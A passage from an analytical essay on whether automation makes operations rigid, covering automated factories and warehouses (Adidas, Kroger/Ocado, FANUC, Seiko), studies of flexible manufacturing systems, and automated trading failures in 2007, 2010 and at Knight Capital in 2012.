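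That explanation suggests that the machines made too narrow a range of shoes, at too small a scale, to compete with factories that already made almost everything else Adidas sold. If so, the problem was limited flexibility rather than a failure to recover from a shock. The case also suggests that automating a plant and placing it close to its market are not enough to make it responsive. Adidas itself was not necessarily rigid. It tried two plants, closed them within a few years and kept some of the methods, which is roughly how a firm should explore new methods.

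### Kroger's grocery warehouses

The most recent big retreat was in groceries. In 2018 Kroger, an American supermarket chain, agreed to use automated warehouses designed by Ocado, a British company. Their robots move over a grid of stacked crates and fetch goods for online orders. Kroger planned 20 of these warehouses, according to Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites*. By late 2025 it was running eight, and in November it announced that it would close three, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger (2025) said that its automated network was "not meeting financial expectations" and expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, which came to $2.5 billion in the end. Ocado Group (2025) announced that Kroger had also agreed to pay it $350 million for the three closures and for dropping a planned site in Charlotte, North Carolina.

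The warehouses Kroger closed seem to have had too little demand nearby. Weak demand for online groceries in general can't be the reason, because Kroger (2026) reported that its online sales rose 20 percent in the quarter that ended in January, after adjusting for closures and the sale of a business. Kroger kept the other five warehouses, in or near cities such as Dallas and Detroit, and said it would continue to use automation where demand was denser. It shifted other orders to its stores and to delivery companies such as Instacart, which could bring groceries to some customers in as little as 30 minutes.

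A shortage of orders hurts an automated warehouse badly because its high fixed costs are spread over fewer orders. In an invented example, the warehouse costs $80 million a year to own and $20 to handle each order, while filling the same orders by hand costs $30 million a year plus $80 an order. At a million orders a year, the automated warehouse is cheaper, at $100 an order against $110. At half a million, it costs $180 an order against $140 by hand, even if every robot works properly. Robert Lutz, who was a senior executive at several carmakers, similarly said GM's plants were so expensive that GM could hope for a return only by running them at full capacity all the time.

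The Kroger closures were therefore mostly due to weak demand, and partly to rigidity. The warehouses apparently worked as designed, but Kroger could not move them to another city or cheaply halve their size. A supermarket whose staff pick online orders can give those staff other work when orders fall. Kroger had committed to the buildings, the machines and a long contract, so more people inside the warehouses would not have solved the rigidity, though a smaller initial commitment might have.

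Similar closures elsewhere fit this reading. In 2026 the Canadian chain Sobeys decided to close its Ocado warehouse in Calgary, largely because of the size and growth rate of Alberta's online grocery market. Automated Warehouse's *Sobeys to close Ocado facility in Calgary* quotes Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, on "early network planning decisions" in markets that had not developed as expected. Steiner has an interest in blaming the planning instead of the robots, but Ocado's technology also serves a growing business in Britain. Ocado Retail's revenue rose 15.1 percent in the first half of its 2026 financial year, and weekly orders reached 554,000, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026).

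Ocado appears to have learned from this. Ocado Group (2026) announced a new warehouse for a European retailer whose current online orders would fill just over half of it on opening. Starting with existing orders makes the investment less dependent on future demand.

NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs started after leaving Apple, had run into the same problem long before. It built a highly automated factory, but a columnist for Assembly recalls that the forecasts were far too optimistic and the machines ran at a tiny fraction of their capacity. NeXT left the hardware business, and its factory never had enough customers to show how well it could adapt to a new product.

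### Plants that kept running

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has the longest record of success. It has run lights-out production since 2001, using robots to build other robots. The magazine *Business 2.0* reported in 2003 that the plant could run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. FANUC has since survived at least one severe shock, in 2009, when worldwide sales of industrial robots fell by nearly half. Its record shows that a company can depend on unattended production for a quarter of a century and survive large swings in demand.

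However, FANUC's situation is unusually favorable. It designs the robots on the line, their controllers and the robots they build. If a new product is awkward for a machine to assemble, FANUC's engineers can change the product. When the line needs a new program, the people who know the machines best already work for the company. A plant that buys its robots from FANUC has none of these advantages, though it can still do well. Fabco-Air, a FANUC customer, had practiced lights-out production for about 18 years by 2023, in part by using robots to collect finished parts from its machines.

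Philips makes electric shavers at a highly automated plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands. *Machine Design* describes 128 robots working with nine people, who check quality. In an older, more detailed account, John Markoff, who visited for *The New York Times* in 2012, also counted 128 robot arms but reported several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China. The nine may be only the quality inspectors, or the number of workers may have fallen. Either way, nine is a poor estimate of how many people the plant needs in order to change, because it would leave out the engineers who design the shavers and program the arms.

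Binne Visser, who managed the Philips shaver assembly line, told Markoff that machines like these could make any consumer device in the world. That may be true of the robot arms, but a shaver line also has grippers, parts feeders and test equipment that fit particular shavers, and somebody has to redesign those for a different device. The plant's success shows that automation can compete with cheap manual labor on a complicated product. To judge the line's adaptability, we would need to know how often Philips introduces a new shaver and how long the line then takes to return to normal output.

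Chinese companies have built the newest examples, often called "dark factories". Ars Technica lists a Jetour plant in Fuzhou that makes SUVs, a Zeekr plant in Ningbo that can produce up to 300,000 cars a year, and a Xiaomi car plant with more than 700 robots. Xiaomi launched its first car, a sedan, in 2024 and an SUV in 2025, so automation has not stopped it from launching products quickly. Xiaomi also employs many engineers. A car plant can have a "dark" welding shop while people still do much of the final assembly.

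These factories carry out tasks successfully at a scale GM never achieved, but they are weaker evidence about how well automated plants recover from change. Most are a few years old, and published descriptions tend to give the number of robots and the annual output, which are good for publicity. They rarely include how many different products share a line, how long a changeover takes, or how many hours of programming each new model needs. Without these numbers, readers can't distinguish a plant that adapts easily from one that has not yet had to adapt.

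### Why famous cases are a bad sample

These cases are not a random sample. GM, Tesla and Adidas were famous companies that had made bold promises about automation, so their failures made the news. When an ordinary staffed factory closes after a bad year, few people outside the town hear about it, and nobody writes that it closed because it employed people.

Uneven press coverage can make automated plants look more likely to fail than staffed ones, even when they are less likely to. Suppose 200 automated plants and 2,000 staffed ones face the same change in their market, and 20 of the automated plants and 300 of the staffed ones close. That is 10 percent of the automated plants and 15 percent of the staffed ones. But if the press covers half of the automated closures and one in fifty of the staffed ones, readers will hear about ten automated failures and only six staffed ones, and will probably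 conclude that automation makes firms fragile.

Reports of success are biased too, because much of what the public knows about lights-out plants comes from companies that sell robots or factory software, or that want to impress investors. Those companies have no reason to advertise a line that took nine months to change over. A plant may also be famous for its automation because it makes one popular product in huge numbers, and has therefore had little need to change.

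The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, argues that manufacturers would be wrong to give up on lights-out factories because of a few prominent failures. It lists the Speedfactories, Tesla and a Craftsman tool factory that Stanley Black & Decker built in Texas. The institute expects cheaper and more flexible robots to remove many of the old obstacles. That forecast may be right, though consultants earn money by helping firms automate. The objection to relying on a few famous cases is sound either way, because to find out whether automated plants are generally less flexible, researchers have to compare many of them, including little-known ones, as Ramchandran Jaikumar did in the 1980s.

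## Did flexible manufacturing systems make production more flexible?

Manufacturers bought flexible manufacturing systems (FMS) to escape the rigidity of earlier automation. In *Manufacturing Automation in Japan*, Kemelhor recalls helping to automate a Ford engine plant in the 1950s. The line used thousands of relays and solenoids to build 3,000 V8 engines a day, and converting it to a V4 or a slant six would have taken three to six months. An FMS that could switch between parts in minutes, with hardly anyone present, would show that automation doesn't have to be rigid.

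### How an FMS works

*A Survey of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Implementations* (Darrow, 1986), conducted at the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, included systems with as few as two general-purpose machine tools supervised by a host computer.

A job begins when a worker clamps a raw casting to a pallet and tells the host computer what it is. The computer looks up the operations the part needs, finds a free machine that can do the first one, and sends a cart or crane to deliver the pallet. It also sends the machine a part program, which lists the tools to use, their paths and the cutting speeds. The machine takes those tools from its magazine, cuts the part and releases the pallet for the next operation. If the next pallet holds a different part, the machine loads another program and other tools. In more advanced systems, the computer can also route pallets around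 a broken machine.

One system in Darrow's database, which started up in Czechoslovakia in 1983, made 40 kinds of cast-iron parts for machine tools. It had eight machining centers (machine tools that change their own cutting tools), two measuring machines, two washing stations and a crane, and it finished 52 parts every 24 hours. People worked only one shift, so if that shift lasted eight hours, the system ran unattended for 16 hours a day.

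Engineers expected flexible manufacturing systems to end a trade-off between cost and variety. Switching an ordinary machine to a different part takes time, so factories make parts in batches and store the ones they don't need yet. Suppose a factory sells *D* units of a part each year, each changeover costs *S*, and storing one unit for a year costs *H*. The cheapest batch size is then √(2*DS*/*H*), and at that size changeovers and storage together cost √(2*DSH*) a year.

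For example, suppose the factory sells 1,200 parts a year, storing a part for a year costs $5, and a changeover costs $300. If all the parts are identical, changeovers and storage add $1.58 to the cost of each one. If customers divide the same 1,200 orders evenly among ten designs, changeovers and storage add $5.00 a part, so the variety costs $3.42 a part. If an FMS cuts the changeover cost to $3, the variety costs only 34 cents a part. *Computer Integrated Flexible Manufacturing*, an article on what the new technology meant for management, described this change as a shift from economies of scale to economies of scope, the savings from making many different products in one place.

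The formula leaves out the cost of preparing a new part, and some firms rarely switched between parts even when the changeover was cheap. Darrow classed systems devoted to one or two parts separately, as "flexible transfer lines", although they used the same technology as any other FMS.

### Similar machines, different results

The best-known comparison is by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School, who studied 35 flexible systems in the United States and 60 in Japan. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money*, the machines in the two countries were similar and did similar work. But the average American system made 10 different components, while the average Japanese system made 93. The typical American company introduced one new product a year on its system, compared with 22 for the typical Japanese company. The Japanese systems also ran at 84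 percent of capacity, compared with 52 percent for the American systems.

The Japanese systems' wider range of parts explains only some of the difference in how many new parts they introduced. The American systems' one new part a year was a tenth of their range, while the Japanese systems' 22 were nearly a quarter of theirs.

Jaikumar blamed American managers. For example, a heavy-equipment maker in the Midwest made only eight different parts a year on its system. The system raised productivity because it lost less time between parts, but managers ran it like a mass-production line and discouraged workers from making changes. The plant had people who might have improved the process, so a lack of such people did not cause its rigidity.

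The gap between the two countries looks much smaller in a larger set of data. *FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989), a study for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, analyzed 799 systems in 26 countries. In each of the five main user countries, including Japan and the United States, systems made an average of 172 to 182 product variants. A few systems with very large numbers of variants inflate these averages, though. About 64 percent of the systems in the Western group, which included Japan, made 50 variants or fewer. Leaving out seven systems with more than 2,000 variants each helped lower that group's average to 98.

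A few unusual plants could have distorted Jaikumar's averages too, and firms may count variants differently. In the IIASA data, average batches were only modestly smaller in Japan than in the United States, at 104 parts compared with 128. Japanese firms probably used their systems more flexibly, but a ninefold difference in variety may not be typical.

Some of the difference may also come from what the firms made. In Darrow's survey, machine tools accounted for about 61 percent of what Japanese systems produced but only 7 percent in the United States, where 27 percent was military equipment. A machine-tool maker needs many different parts in small numbers, regardless of who manages the factory. These shares are rough because Darrow worked from published articles that often left out details.

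Better hardware is a less likely explanation for the Japanese lead. In Tchijov's data, the average American system cost $11.7 million, compared with $7.8 million in Japan, and was the most technically complex among the five countries. Some of that money went toward extreme precision for aerospace firms, but it apparently did not lead to more variety. Tchijov adds that the main Japanese suppliers were returning to simpler systems, usually with three or four machining centers.

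The IIASA data also fit poorly with the idea that having fewer people makes production less flexible. Japanese firms reported the largest staff cuts, by a factor of 6, along with the smallest batches and the largest reduction in lead time, by a factor of 6.8. American firms cut staff by a factor of 4.7, while British and West German firms cut staff by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 and worked in larger batches. Four countries are far too few to show that cutting staff makes a plant flexible, but Japan should have done worse if removing people from the machines reliably made production rigid.

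### Circuit boards and paper

In *Flexibility and Performance*, Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1991) pointed out another weakness in Jaikumar's comparison. Like other researchers at the time, he measured only the variety of parts. These studies also equated owning an FMS with being flexible, although an FMS usually handles only one family of products and a plant can get flexibility from broadly skilled workers or reliable suppliers.

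The same researchers then collected their own data from 31 plants that assembled printed circuit boards for 14 electronics firms in the United States, Europe and Japan. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine (1992), in *An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly*, measured three kinds of flexibility separately:

- Mix flexibility combines the number of board models, the number of board sizes, the range of component densities and the number of product categories. One plant made only two boards, while another made 2,002 models in 300 sizes.
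- New-product flexibility is the time from defining a new board to producing the first batch for sale, which ranged from 2 to 36 months.
- Volume flexibility is how much monthly output varied, with a penalty for high costs and frequent repairs.

Of the three, new-product flexibility is closest to adaptability, although a planned new board is much easier to handle than an unexpected change.

The researchers looked for characteristics that predicted each kind of flexibility, after allowing for production volume, the complexity of the boards and the number of production lines. A dash means they did not keep the characteristic as a predictor.

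| Plants with more of this | Product mix | New products | Volume flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines linked by automatic transfer | Narrower | – | Higher |
| Expensive machines | Narrower | Slower | – |
| Newer surface-mount assembly | Narrower | – | – |
| Workers in problem-solving groups | Wider | Faster | – |
| Workers who regularly use computers | Wider | – | – |
| Assembly work done by subcontractors | Wider | Faster | Higher |
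| Components reused across boards | Wider | Faster | – |
| Pay tied to plant or division results | – | – | Higher |

More automated plants made a narrower mix of boards, and plants with more expensive machines were slower to introduce new ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because most of the equipment was programmable. They attribute the result to plants using the automated machines for their largest batches, which left the machines' ability to switch between boards largely unused.

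The evidence that automation improves volume flexibility is less convincing. The score divides variation in output by a sum of cost and repairs, so a machine that made assembly cheaper would raise the score even if output varied no more than before.

Plants with a wider mix also tended to introduce new boards faster; the correlation between mix and development time was −0.52. The same practices may help with both. Reusing components, for example, means fewer parts to store and program for existing boards, and less to prepare for a new one. A wider mix did not clearly raise costs or defects, but only 25 plants reported their costs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in cost.

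The individual rows of the table may be unreliable because Suarez and colleagues began with 27 plant characteristics, picked those that correlated most strongly with each kind of flexibility, and tested them on the same plants. Of the 81 possible pairings, about four would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance alone. The sample was also not random, since all but one of the firms belonged to research programs at MIT. The negative result for automation is somewhat more reliable because it appears in three measures, though modern plants probably score high on all three.

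Upton's *What Really Makes Factories Flexible?* (1995) found a similar result in a very different industry. In a study of more than 60 North American factories that made fine paper, flexibility depended much more on the people in the operation than on any technical factor. An earlier notice of the research, Harvard Business Review's *Manufacturing Flexibility* (1993), said that computerization had made factories more rigid, and listed workers' experience in the industry among the influences on flexibility.

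Upton attributes this partly to management. Many managers had turned to computer integration as a quick fix, which let them avoid deciding exactly what kind of flexibility they needed. For instance, one paper mill might need to switch quickly between two grades of paper, while another might need to make 30 grades but can switch between them slowly. Even after deciding, managers would have had to change the plant's goals, pay, training and working practices.

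Both studies compare plants that had workers, so neither tests what happens when the workers leave. They do show that buying programmable equipment was not enough to make a plant flexible. In the circuit-board plants, the workers who seemed to help were those involved in solving problems, not just loading or watching machines.

### Running the machines and changing them

Seiko's watch factory was one of the most automated plants Jaikumar described, and also one of the most flexible. It had 150 robots, could make 3,000 different watches and took about 15 seconds to switch between models. Its 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new models, three a day, instead of tending the machines.

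Other Japanese plants had similar arrangements. In 1986 Kemelhor visited a Yamazaki Mazak machine-tool factory where nobody worked the third shift or Sundays, which would leave it unattended for 72 hours a week if shifts lasted eight hours. But 60 of its roughly 300 employees were engineers, and the factory had cut the delivery time for a machine from about 90 days to 14.

At another Seiko factory, which made clocks, automatic lathes ran day and night with only occasional attention. The plant still had about 700 employees, many on three shifts, and workers assembled the clocks by hand. Its 60 engineers and technicians designed the products and also designed and maintained the machinery, so when a new clock needed a part that was awkward to make, they could change either the part or the machine.

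American firms more often depended on outsiders for such changes. According to Tchijov, they usually bought complete systems, while many machine builders in Japan and Europe developed some parts of their systems themselves, including software. A firm that writes its own control software already employs people who know how to change it.

In *Manufacturing Innovation and American Industrial Competitiveness*, Cohen and Zysman concluded from the Japanese plants that a firm can use the same machines rigidly or flexibly. They argued that a firm gains an advantage from being able to keep changing its production system, which takes more than knowing how to run an automated factory. In their account, the best Japanese firms changed production continuously, with skilled workers who understood the changes, while American firms tended to wait and then make one large, risky change. They acknowledged that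 there was little systematic evidence for such differences at the time.

Losing operators and losing engineers can have very different effects. In an invented example, four engineers at a plant each work 1,800 hours a year, or 7,200 hours in total. Keeping the system running takes 3,600 of those hours, which leaves 3,600 for preparing new parts. Each new part takes 160 hours, so the plant can introduce 3,600/160 = 22.5 new parts a year, whether it has twenty operators or none.

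Now suppose the firm keeps only two engineers. Keeping the system running takes all their time, so the plant introduces no new parts. It still makes its existing parts at least as cheaply as before, since it pays two fewer salaries. Until customers want something new, the accounts will show the saving but not the lost ability to introduce new parts.

Operators can matter too, if they help with redesign. If they had been warning the engineers about loose fixtures and vibrating cuts, removing the operators might increase the time needed to prepare a part from 160 hours to 240, and the plant would then introduce 15 new parts a year instead of 22.5. The circuit-board plants with more workers in problem-solving groups may have benefited from this kind of help.

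Fixed equipment therefore fits the FMS evidence worst of the three explanations for rigid plants, because similar programmable machines were rigid in some firms and flexible in others. A lack of people is harder to separate from bad management, because managers decide how many engineers to employ.

### Firms choose their own machines

All these studies compare different plants over roughly the same period, not the same plant before and after it automated. This matters because firms tend to automate where demand is steady. A plant with a standing order for a million identical boards will probably have more automation and less variety, even if the machines have no effect on its flexibility. Suarez and colleagues adjusted for production volume, which removes some of this problem, but two plants with the same volume can still have very different customers.

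How firms choose equipment can also bias the results the other way. A book from the National Academies Press argues that an FMS is more valuable to firms that make parts in batches and often have to modify them. If such firms bought most of the systems, FMS plants would look flexible partly because those firms already needed variety. The circuit-board plants seem closer to the first case, because they ran their largest batches on their most automated machines.

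The Seiko example has a related problem. Three new models a day is a very high rate, but most of them may have been small variations that the robots could already handle, such as a new dial on an existing watch movement. Making these would show flexibility but not adaptability. A better test of adaptability would be how quickly the factory could start making a watch with a movement its machines had never assembled.

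These comparisons suggest that a plant can have very few operators and still introduce new products quickly, if it keeps enough engineers. None of them measures recovery from an unexpected change, such as a sudden loss of customers or a new material that ruins the cutting tools. A plant that is very good at planned launches could still take weeks to notice a problem on an unattended night shift.

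### Better software and the people who use it

The software in these plants is about forty years old, and programming a new part has since become easier. Suppose that 100 of the 160 hours spent on each new part in the invented plant went into programming, and that modern software cuts this to 10. The four engineers could then introduce about 51 new parts a year instead of 22.5. Even if programming took no time, fixtures and trial cuts would still take 60 hours per part, which would limit the plant to 60 new parts a year.

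Easier programming also helps only if somebody at the plant can do it. In *How companies can pursue ‘positive-sum automation’*, Stackpole reports an example from MIT researcher Ben Armstrong. A medium-sized manufacturer in Ohio bought a robot to add a shift because workers were hard to find. Consultants set the robot up and left. Nobody on the staff could program it, so it sat idle.

Armstrong and Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, argue that such problems are common but avoidable. They call automation "zero-sum" when a firm gains productivity but loses flexibility because its process becomes more expensive to change. "Positive-sum" automation improves both. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* (2023) lists three conditions for achieving it: designing robots that line employees can easily train and debug, identifying tasks to automate from the bottom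 up, and choosing the right measures of success.

The first condition would let the people closest to the machines do some of the redesign work, so that a small change does not have to wait for an engineer or a consultant. The third condition matters because a firm that counts only labor saved or parts per hour will see no benefit in a robot that is easy to reprogram, at least until the product changes.

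Their argument fits the older studies well, but it rests mostly on factory visits and individual examples. The firms that succeeded may have been better managed to begin with, so a badly managed firm might gain much less from the same easy-to-use robots. A stronger test would be to compare similar plants that gave their operators different amounts of control over the same robots.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Shah describes a worker who oversees several robots and says the easier job leaves 20 percent of the working day for thinking about improvements. If ten operators each worked 1,800 hours a year and used 20 percent of that time the same way, they would spend 3,600 hours on improvements, as much as the invented plant's four engineers spend on new parts. A firm could instead treat those hours as idle time and dismiss two of the ten operators. Output would stay the same at first, but the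 firm would lose all the time its operators had spent on improvements.

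## How did automated trading behave when markets changed suddenly?

Securities firms have automated decisions that factories usually left to people. A trading program decides what to buy, how much and when, often thousands of times a day, whereas a machine tool follows a path that an engineer chose in advance. A firm can change its trading strategy by changing only code, so if automated trading has still been brittle, fixed machinery can't be the reason.

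Trading programs also work in conditions set mostly by other traders, many of which are programs too. Each program's own orders also move the prices it responds to. Conditions can therefore change suddenly because the programs are reacting to one another. The pump plant did not have this difficulty, since cast iron stays the same whatever the scheduling program does.

### From prices to orders

A simple trading program repeats one loop. It reads recent prices and calculates a signal, such as how far a stock has fallen relative to the market. It converts the signal into a desired holding, compares that with what the firm already owns, and orders the difference. If the order is large, an execution algorithm splits it into small pieces over minutes or hours, and a router picks an exchange for each piece. At some point, the software should check the order against limits on its size and on the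 firm's total exposure.

Automated trading can go wrong in at least three ways. The strategy may no longer fit the market, several sensible programs may interact badly, or the firm may install the wrong code. Installing the wrong code can happen on an ordinary day, so it is weak evidence about adaptability. The best-documented episodes, in 2007, 2010 and 2012, involved different mixtures of these three problems.

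### August 2007: many funds with the same bets

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5 and 30 percent of their value. Nearly all of them chose stocks with computer models. Many were "market-neutral", meaning that for every $100 of stocks they owned, they had sold short another $100 (borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price). A general rise or fall in the market should barely affect such a fund, and the market hardly moved on the first two days of losses.

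The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With *N* stocks, the weight on stock *i* is −(*Rᵢ* − *Rₘ*)/*N*, where *Rᵢ* is its return the previous day and *Rₘ* is the average return. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy buys and shorts equal amounts.

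The rule makes money because many price movements reverse. A stock often falls because somebody needs to sell in a hurry, and it recovers once that seller has finished. Whoever buys in the meantime earns a small profit for supplying liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much.

In an invented example, a fund with $25 of its own money holds $100 of stock B, which fell yesterday, and is short $100 of stock A, which rose. On an ordinary day, B rises 0.1 percent and A falls 0.1 percent, so the fund makes 20 cents, or 0.8 percent of its capital. Then a larger fund with the same positions has to raise cash, so it sells B and buys back A. B falls 1.5 percent, A rises 1.5 percent, and the first fund loses $3, or 12 percent of its capital. The next morning, the first fund's trading rule selects B as a stock to buy because it has lagged again.

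The simulated losses looked much like this. The table shows the strategy's daily return with the standard amount of borrowing and with four times as much (a leverage ratio of 8 to 1, as in the example). It also shows what $100 invested at the higher ratio on Tuesday morning would have been worth each evening.

| August 2007 | Standard leverage | 8:1 leverage | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.36 |
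| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.56 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.89 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.62 |

Friday's rebound is the main reason to think forced selling caused the losses. If the strategy had stopped working for a lasting economic reason, prices would probably have stayed where they were. Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds sold their positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. These sales hurt funds with similar portfolios, which then cut their positions and made the losses worse.

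Cutting risk was prudent but costly. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday night would have ended Friday with about $84 instead of $93, and one that closed them all would have stayed at $75. But nobody knew on Thursday that the selling was over, and a fund could wait only if its lenders let it. Leaving the program alone worked out better that week, but that is a poor guide to what a manager should do the next time a model loses a quarter of its capital in three days.

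The funds were similar because their researchers studied the same price records, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial risk software. No fund could see how many others held the same positions, and as a result they failed together.

A slower problem had also been developing, and it fits the idea of an outdated strategy better. In the simulation, the rule's average daily return fell from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007 as more money pursued the same trades. These returns ignore trading costs, so no real fund earned them. To match its 1998 return, a fund in 2007 would have needed leverage of almost 9 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Borrowing more kept results looking normal while the strategy became less profitable, much as control software can hide tool wear.

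The risk models contributed to this. Strategies that buy falling stocks and sell rising ones tend to calm the market, and calm markets produce low estimates of risk, which seem to justify more borrowing. In defense, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo were not persuaded, because events that improbable should never happen. They concluded that the models must have been wrong, and that one thing the models left out was the effect of the funds' own selling.

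When other hedge funds collapsed in August 1998, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. Less money was invested in it then, and funds had probably borrowed less. The rule was identical in both years, so its brittleness in 2007 came from how many funds used it and how much they had borrowed.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used detailed transaction data to trace the start of the selling to July. They found a short burst on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6. They also found that traders who normally supplied liquidity began pulling back on August 8, just when the funds needed buyers. In both papers, Khandani and Lo infer all this from simulations and public prices, and they repeatedly warn that they could be wrong.

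### May 6, 2010: a seller that ignored the price

The "flash crash" took minutes instead of days. Investors were already worried about Greece's debts, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down about 1.5 percent, according to testimony by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator (Schapiro, 2010). The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest that afternoon and closed down 348.

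The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly investigated the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its stock holdings. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

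Under this rule, if 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If volume jumps to 100,000, it sells 9,000. This is reasonable on a normal day, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. The rule fails when volume rises for another reason, as it did here.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little. They soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling too, often to each other. Regulators called this "hot potato" trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, because the same contracts passed rapidly from firm to firm. It added a lot of volume but almost no real demand. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) explained that the mutual fund's algorithm reacted to the extra volume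 by selling faster.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the previous three days. The relationship between price changes and their holdings did not change significantly as prices fell. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term sellers outnumbered longer-term buyers by roughly 34,000. The programs were working as usual, absorbing small imbalances for a few seconds, but this imbalance was far larger than any they had ever held. Slower market makers did change their behavior, and some did not trade at all that day.

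CME, the company that ran the exchange, objected to the regulators' focus on one seller. Its response, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and less than 9 percent of volume while the orders ran. The second figure is weak evidence that the seller had little effect, because the algorithm was designed to stay near 9 percent of volume regardless of its effect on the market. It is better to compare the sales with the buyers available. The 35,000 contracts sold before the low point were about as large as the whole imbalance between sellers and buyers.

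But CME's argument has some merit, because the seller finished the whole program in about 20 minutes and so must have sold the remaining 40,000 contracts while prices were recovering. Heavy selling can't have caused a crash without thin demand and nervous firms. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large fake sell orders that day, and he later pleaded guilty.

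The same company had made a sale this large before. According to the regulators' summary, reproduced with MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume in that earlier sale, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human involvement because the algorithms also differed. An algorithm with a price limit might have avoided the trouble without anybody watching it.

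### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It triggers when a chain of orders is about to push the price beyond a preset range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. During the pause, traders can submit, change or cancel orders, but no orders execute. The exchange then sets a single opening price from the waiting orders, and normal trading resumes. Prices stabilized immediately, soon began to rise, and by 3:08 were nearly back to where they had started.

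Such a pause is a circuit breaker, and it gives a tightly coupled process some slack. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop between falling prices and automatic selling, and by letting buyers' orders collect in one place. But it did not bring the market back to normal. According to an account by the futures industry group FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly closed, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

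Individual stocks had no comparable safeguard and fared worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could decide what to do. Some staff feared a catastrophe that, in the regulators' words, their strategies "were not designed to handle", and a number of firms withdrew completely. Each firm had good reason to be cautious, but together they left so few buyers that more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

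In one market, the exchange stopped and restarted trading for everyone at once, while in the other, firms stopped separately and left the remaining orders with almost nothing to trade against. Escalating to a person is a sensible rule for one firm, but it can make a market more fragile if every firm reaches its threshold in the same minute and trading continues without them.

Circuit breakers can also cause harm. China introduced one for its stock markets in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and an early close after 7 percent. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. The closures probably happened partly because investors rushed to sell before the next threshold locked them in. A pause works best when the cause of the fall is temporary and traders expect to trade again soon. When investors have lasting reasons to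 sell, it mainly postpones the fall.

### August 1, 2012: old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the mistake in detail.

Knight's router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg, an old feature of the router, in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the function that counted how many shares the child orders had bought or sold. Without that count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change because the feature was no longer in use.

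In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

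On August 1, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Then 212 customer orders reached servers where the flag activated the old code. The router kept sending smaller child orders for customer orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in short positions.

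Senior staff almost immediately saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit. The technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is usually a good first response to a software failure, but here it let incoming orders activate the old code on those servers too.

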